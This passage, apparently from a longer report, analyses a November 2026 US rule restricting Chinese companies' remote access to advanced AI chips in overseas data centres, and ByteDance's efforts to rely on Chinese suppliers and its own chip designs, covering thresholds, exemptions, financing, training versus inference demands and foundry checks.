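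757 H200s and their servers draw about one megawatt, while the Ulanqab campus in Inner Mongolia has 221 megawatts of computing equipment. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. It still allows some research. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips about as fast at arithmetic as the H200, so 757 H200s could do the same training in five months. They would be of little use for the much larger models that ByteDance's researchers want to build. The Aolani plan is more than 100 times the threshold.

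ByteDance cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading its work over many small sites. Data centres that share resources and balance work between them count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A licence is also required if an operator installs chips for other customers and later switches those chips to a Chinese company. Faisal adds that if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose who owns it, the rule presumes that the exporter knows the use is prohibited.

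Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which would matter to any operator that hopes to buy more Nvidia chips.

The other requirement depends on the destination. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Microsoft can therefore still supply its own data centres in Johor without a licence, but Aolani cannot. Of the five countries, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil have large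 ByteDance or TikTok projects.

### What the recommendation exemption covers

The customer requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies. BIS says it exempted them because they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance because recommending videos is the core of its business.

It should cover the models that rank TikTok's feed and suggest products in its shop. BIS's examples do not mention choosing advertisements, but it probably covers that too because the work is very similar. It would not cover training Seed's language models, the chatbots and video generators built on them, or the AI services that ByteDance sells to other businesses.

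Some work could serve both recommender systems and chatbots. If ByteDance trained a language model to describe videos so that TikTok's feed could recommend them more accurately, the same model could also answer questions in a chatbot. To tell these uses apart, an operator would have to know what its customer was running, because the same accelerators can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

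The exemption may also do little to help companies bring new equipment into the five named countries, because the shipping requirement exempts only US-headquartered companies. A Malaysian operator that wants Nvidia chips solely for TikTok's feed would probably still need a licence to receive them. Finland is not one of the five. Garcia Herrero says ByteDance's data centres there are "potentially in scope", but the rule should have little effect on them if they only store data and recommend videos.

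### Nvidia's condition and the first effects

Nvidia had already begun to pressure the rental business. In early November 2026 it reportedly told data-centre customers that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). An operator that earns $1 billion a year from Chinese customers would need about $1.04 billion from others. A large, diversified cloud company could meet this condition while still renting thousands of chips to ByteDance, but a company built around ByteDance would have to find many new customers quickly.

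Lenders reacted within days of the rule. According to Faisal's summary of Bloomberg's reports, several banks were reconsidering a $480 million loan to Aolani, and five lenders were discussing whether to pull out. Some lenders delayed Bridge's loan to make further checks. Citigroup and JPMorgan, which are also coordinating ByteDance's own loan, added a clause that makes Bridge responsible for complying with US export controls and could let lenders declare a default. Bloomberg had not reported any cancelled deals.

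Malaysia has more at stake than most countries. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) quotes an unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project as saying that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". This is one person's estimate, and others in the industry thought that sites serving social media and e-commerce would be less affected. Malaysia's government has told data centres to comply with the US rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

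ABC News reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. ByteDance holds no public earnings calls and is not known to have commented. The rule was still in force in early December 2026, and public comments were open until 19 January 2027. BIS is not known to have granted or refused a licence for any data centre that serves ByteDance.

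### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS argues the rule is a logical extension of the existing controls. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to ByteDance anywhere in the world, but ByteDance could rent the same computing power. If the aim is to limit the models Chinese companies can train, it makes little difference who owns the chips. BIS says advanced models could help China's military and intelligence services develop weapons, run cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Lau's remarks suggest the rule will at least slow Chinese companies down.

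That does not show that ByteDance's models pose the dangers BIS describes. The rule applies to a company because of where it is headquartered, without any finding that it works for the military. This makes the rule harder to evade through front companies, but it also covers a lot of ordinary commercial work, only part of which falls under the recommendation exemption.

There is also a commercial objection. Before he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, Jensen Huang had argued for loose export controls because American companies competing abroad help hold back their Chinese rivals. This argument serves Nvidia's interests but could still be right. If ByteDance cannot rent Nvidia chips, it has more reason to pay for Chinese ones. Rented chips also remain in foreign data centres, where the United States can later cut off access, as it has now done.

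The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable", and urges companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice now have three months to get licenses for contracts they had good reason to think were lawful.

The rule's origin may also affect how long it lasts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes chip rules itself, but its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing this one. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took this as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule and that the White House had forced it through. Commerce will still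 handle the licence applications. The US trade truce with China ends on 10 January 2027, and Garcia Herrero expects the rule's future to depend on trade talks between the two countries, in which China can use its control of rare earths as leverage.

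## Can Chinese chips and ByteDance's own designs replace Nvidia's?

ByteDance has bought Chinese accelerators since at least 2023, and in December 2026 it said it had trained a family of models on Chinese chips. But Chinese suppliers cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, and the largest training runs are the hardest to move off Nvidia's chips. ByteDance is also designing an accelerator. There is no report that it has gone into mass production, and the US rule of November 2026 makes it much harder for a foreign factory to mass-produce it.

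### Purchases from Chinese suppliers

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. ByteDance bought Ascend 910B chips in 2023, two people told Reuters. Nvidia was still its main supplier. Another source said ByteDance had set aside $2 billion for Nvidia chips that year and held A100s and H100s bought before the United States restricted them.

In 2024 Huawei could not keep up with ByteDance's orders. Reuters reported that September that ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910Bs but had received fewer than 30,000 by July. Omdia estimated that ByteDance ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, more than twice the full Huawei order. Reuters also reported that ByteDance planned to train a new model mainly on Huawei's chips. A ByteDance spokesperson said the premise was wrong and that no new model was in development. That response seems to address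 the claim about the model more than the one about the orders.

The shortage continued into 2025. That September, four people told Reuters that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips because Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, had too few to sell. Three people in engineering roles at Chinese technology companies said Nvidia's chips also performed better, according to The Express Tribune (2025). ByteDance did not reply to Reuters.

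The figures for 2026 are less complete. Reuters' sources say that Huawei and Cambricon are long-standing suppliers and that ByteDance will keep buying from them, but they give no quantities, so it is hard to tell whether Huawei now delivers on time.

More is known about Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller supplier that develops GPUs in Shanghai. Charlene Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, describes a reported plan by ByteDance to buy at least 50,000 of its inference chips. A week earlier, Howard Liu (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, had reported in the South China Morning Post that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar's processors at a favourable price. ByteDance did not immediately respond to the newspaper. The two reports may well describe the same deal.

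The same two people said ByteDance was talking to several other Chinese chipmakers. Analysts group Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame with Iluvatar as smaller suppliers. Buying from many of them would get ByteDance more chips, but its engineers would have to adapt their models to each maker's own software.

### Why training is harder to move than inference

Most AI code runs on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. To use another maker's chip, engineers have to replace or rewrite the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. For inference, they can check the new routines by running the same finished model on both chips and comparing the answers. Training is harder to check because there is no finished model to compare with, and a small numerical error can build up over weeks before anyone notices.

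Training also needs far more memory than answering users. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes when it answers users, so it fits on a single H20 or H200. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, including the next correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. Training the same model this way takes 1,120 gigabytes, or at least eight H200s, not counting the data that passes through the model.

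The links between chips also matter more in training than in running a chatbot. In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on part of the data and must combine their corrections to the model before any can take the next step. Slow links leave all the chips waiting, and one broken chip can stop the run. A chatbot's servers work mostly independently, so if one fails, the others keep running.

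Chinese developers are making quick progress on software for inference. On 26 November 2026 DeepSeek released new code for Huawei's Ascend 950 that runs one step in reading a user's prompt at up to 425 trillion operations per second, or 98.5% of the chip's maximum, according to 吕. Better software can therefore make this step almost no faster. These figures imply that the chip's maximum is about 431 trillion operations per second. If that is for 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's H200 is more than twice as fast.

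Memory is a harder constraint because Chinese chips have too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an accelerator's processor and feed it data quickly. The developer MiniMax designed its M4 model around this shortage, cutting the memory needed for each token of a conversation to a quarter of the previous version's and moving most of that data to ordinary solid-state drives. ByteDance could use similar methods for Doubao, but they do little to reduce the memory needed for training, most of which holds the model's weights and the corrections to them.

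### The Seed-OSS models

In December 2026, Seed said it had finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. Because ByteDance disclosed this itself, it is firmer than most of what is known about the company's hardware. ByteDance expects the experience to prepare it for larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese processors, according to Yicai Global.

ByteDance did not say which chips it used, how many, for how long or at what cost. It also did not say how efficiently they ran or how often they failed, figures that would show whether the method is practical for bigger models.

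The first Seed-OSS model, which ByteDance released in August 2025, gives some idea of the scale. It has 36 billion weights and learned from 12 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a run of that size needs:

6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

If ByteDance used 10,000 chips with a maximum speed of 431 trillion operations per second each, and got 35% of that in practice, they would finish in about 20 days. If the run on Chinese chips was of similar size, ByteDance could have done it with a fraction of the Ascends it ordered in 2024.

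The models that Zhu Wenjia wants to build are much larger. Training even a 36-billion-weight model on 100 trillion tokens would take eight times as long, and a bigger model would take longer still. Seed's announcement is good evidence that ByteDance's engineers have solved the basic software problems, but it gives little indication of whether the company can get enough Chinese chips, or link enough of them together, to train its best models. ByteDance has not said that it trained Doubao's main models this way.

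### ByteDance's own chips

ByteDance started an AI chip team in 2019, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, and Reuters says it began hiring seriously in 2022. The team set out to build an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one customer or task. A company that keeps running the same few kinds of AI model can leave out whatever those models don't use, which saves money and electricity. Google has done this for years with its Tensor Processing Units, and LatePost says ByteDance followed Google's example.

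In June 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance was working on a 5-nanometre AI chip with the American designer Broadcom. (The number labels the manufacturing process, and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area.) Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry (contract chip manufacturer), would make it. Two people said the chip would comply with US export limits, and one of them said the design was well under way. ByteDance did not respond to Reuters but told Yicai the next day that the report was false (Lv, 2024, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Denies Reported Tie-Up With Broadcom on Advanced AI Chip*).

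In Bloomberg's account, *TikTok-owner ByteDance is talking with U.S. tech firm Broadcom* (Zheping Huang, 2024), one person said the companies had discussed such a chip but had no deal. If so, ByteDance could fairly object to Reuters' description of a joint project. The same person said Broadcom already supplied an older 7-nanometre AI processor for ByteDance's data centres. Few later reports about ByteDance's chips mention this processor, and the number in use is not public.

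In December 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance's chip design unit had about 1,000 staff and had made progress with taping out (sending to a foundry) a processor said to match Nvidia's H20 at a lower cost. The American Bazaar's summary of the report, which includes no response from ByteDance, adds that the company was developing its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and buying stakes in memory start-ups. Matching the H20 is a sensible goal for inference, though a modest one for training.

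Two months later Reuters reported that the chip was called SeedChip and that ByteDance had much larger plans for it. The company was negotiating for Samsung to make the inference chip, expected samples by the end of March 2026, and planned to produce at least 100,000 units that year, rising to as many as 350,000. According to Aaj TV's *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (2026), a spokesperson called the information about the project "inaccurate" but did not specify whether that meant the foundry, the quantities or the whole story.

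If SeedChip is the processor said to match the H20, 100,000 SeedChips would have the arithmetic power of about 15,000 H200s. At the H20's price they would be worth $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion, less than a tenth of the 85 billion yuan that ByteDance reportedly set aside for processors in 2026. So even a successful first year would have replaced only a small part of what ByteDance buys.

LatePost reported in November 2026 that ByteDance's AI chip had reached tape-out that year but performed worse than expected, and that the team was working on a successor. Shi Yunfeng, who led the team, had resigned and was handing over his duties (TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says*, 2026). TechNode does not call the chip SeedChip, but its timing and purpose match SeedChip's. Given the report, ByteDance's February denial probably did not mean that it had no such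 project.

### Processors that are not accelerators

*Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026) cites a June 2026 Reuters report that ByteDance and the American chip company Qualcomm were discussing custom designs for other kinds of chip. One source said the designs included video processing units, with mass production planned by the end of the year. Three sources stressed that the outcome was uncertain, and the companies had signed nothing. Video processors would help ByteDance because it handles so much video, but they don't run chatbots.

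Days later, *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Wency Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance was also working with Qualcomm on a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs a server. Three people said ByteDance wanted to finish the design by early 2027 and start mass production in the second half of that year. One said ByteDance had used an earlier version internally since late 2025.

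Demand for CPUs is growing because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, spend more time running programs and calling other software. ByteDance could make its servers cheaper with its own CPU, but it would still need accelerators.

In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for smartphone chips. The purchase could make ByteDance the second-largest customer of MediaTek's custom-chip (ASIC) business after Google, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026). The companies had not finalised the deal, and the number of chips was not public.

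### From design to data centre

A chip project can fail at several points after the design is finished. Once the design is sent to the foundry, a step called tape-out, the foundry usually needs a few months to make samples. Engineers then test the samples. If the chip is too slow or has a serious fault, the team has to revise the design and pay for another tape-out. ByteDance's accelerator seems to have got this far.

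A chip that passes its tests still needs production capacity at a foundry, which other customers have often reserved, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory was in such short supply in early 2026 that ByteDance's talks with Samsung, which unlike TSMC makes memory as well as processors, covered it too. One of Reuters' sources said this made the deal especially attractive. The United States has restricted exports of HBM to China since December 2024, so a Chinese foundry could not simply order it from Samsung.

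A packaging company then mounts the processor and its memory on a substrate, a layered board that is also scarce. Wang reports that Huawei's chip design arm, the Chinese processor maker Hygon, ByteDance and large packaging companies are competing for substrates, even as suppliers expand. ByteDance wouldn't need to buy substrates if it bought only finished accelerators, so its interest suggests that it expects to produce its own chips in large numbers.

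The reported figure of 100 billion yuan a year for substrates by 2030 is hard to believe, though. It is nearly half of ByteDance's reported 2026 AI budget of just over 200 billion yuan, and substrates normally make up a small part of an accelerator's cost. Either ByteDance is planning for an enormous number of chips, or the figure covers more than substrates.

Finally, ByteDance has to install the chips and adapt its models to them. This should be easier for ByteDance than for a chip start-up, because ByteDance develops its own models and can design them together with the chips.

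| Project | Furthest stage reported | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 5-nanometre chip with Broadcom | Design or early talks, June 2024 | Possibly already abandoned |
| In-house AI accelerator | Tape-out in 2026, with disappointing performance | Its successor's speed, a foundry licence, HBM, substrates |
| Video processors with Qualcomm | Talks, June 2026 | No signed contract, access to a foundry |
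| Next-generation CPU | In design; an earlier version in internal use | Access to a foundry |
| Custom chips from MediaTek | Advanced talks, October 2026 | No final contract, US limits on the finished chip |

The CPU is the only one of these that ByteDance has reportedly put to use, and nobody has said how many it made.

### The new checks on foundries

The US rule of November 2026, which limits renting chips abroad, also closed a route that Chinese designers used to reach foreign foundries. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted accelerators. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the presumption applies to chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre processes or finer ones.

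Until November there were three ways to overcome that presumption, according to an April notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). The designer could be on a list of approved or authorised companies, or either the foundry or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip was small enough. That generally meant fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

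The new rule leaves fewer of these options to designers in China and other places that need a licence for advanced chips. The Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reports a sharp cut in the fast track for approved packaging companies, meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through shell companies in third countries.

TSMC acted within a day or so. It halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below for customers without a US licence, two people told Reuters. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips use processes of 7 nanometres or less. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) says TSMC now also checks customers' parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders placed through overseas subsidiaries. The Financial Times reported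 that Samsung, ByteDance's other possible foundry, suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

This undermines the approach Reuters described in 2024, when ByteDance's chip was supposed to be legal because it stayed within US performance limits. A foundry must now presume that an advanced Chinese design is restricted, however slow the chip is. The same presumption probably covers ByteDance's CPU and video processors, because it depends on the manufacturing process, not the chip's purpose.

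ByteDance might still be able to work through a foreign designer. MediaTek is on the approved list, which contains no mainland Chinese companies, and the original list of January 2025 also included Broadcom and Qualcomm. The presumption would probably not apply to a chip that TSMC made for one of them. But a finished chip above the US limits would still need a licence before it went to ByteDance, and officials might treat a custom chip as the customer's design. It is not known whether the MediaTek talks continued after the rule.

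### The 2027 budget

On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Two people said ByteDance would spend more on its own AI chips and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. The companies were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce its new rule before deciding how much to move. ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

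Tencent's plans indicate the possible scale of a switch. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering spending as much as half of its budget for buying and renting them on alternatives. No similar figure is available for ByteDance. Alibaba is better placed to switch because it already has its own AI chip, the Zhenwu.

Reuters' sources doubted that Chinese factories could meet the extra demand. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has faced limits on expanding its output, and Chinese designers can no longer count on TSMC or Samsung for advanced chips. ByteDance may therefore have trouble buying as many Chinese chips as it budgets for, particularly as Huawei is also expected to remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier in 2027. Industry executives and analysts also warned that relying on Chinese chips could slow the development of AI models. Three of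 Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.
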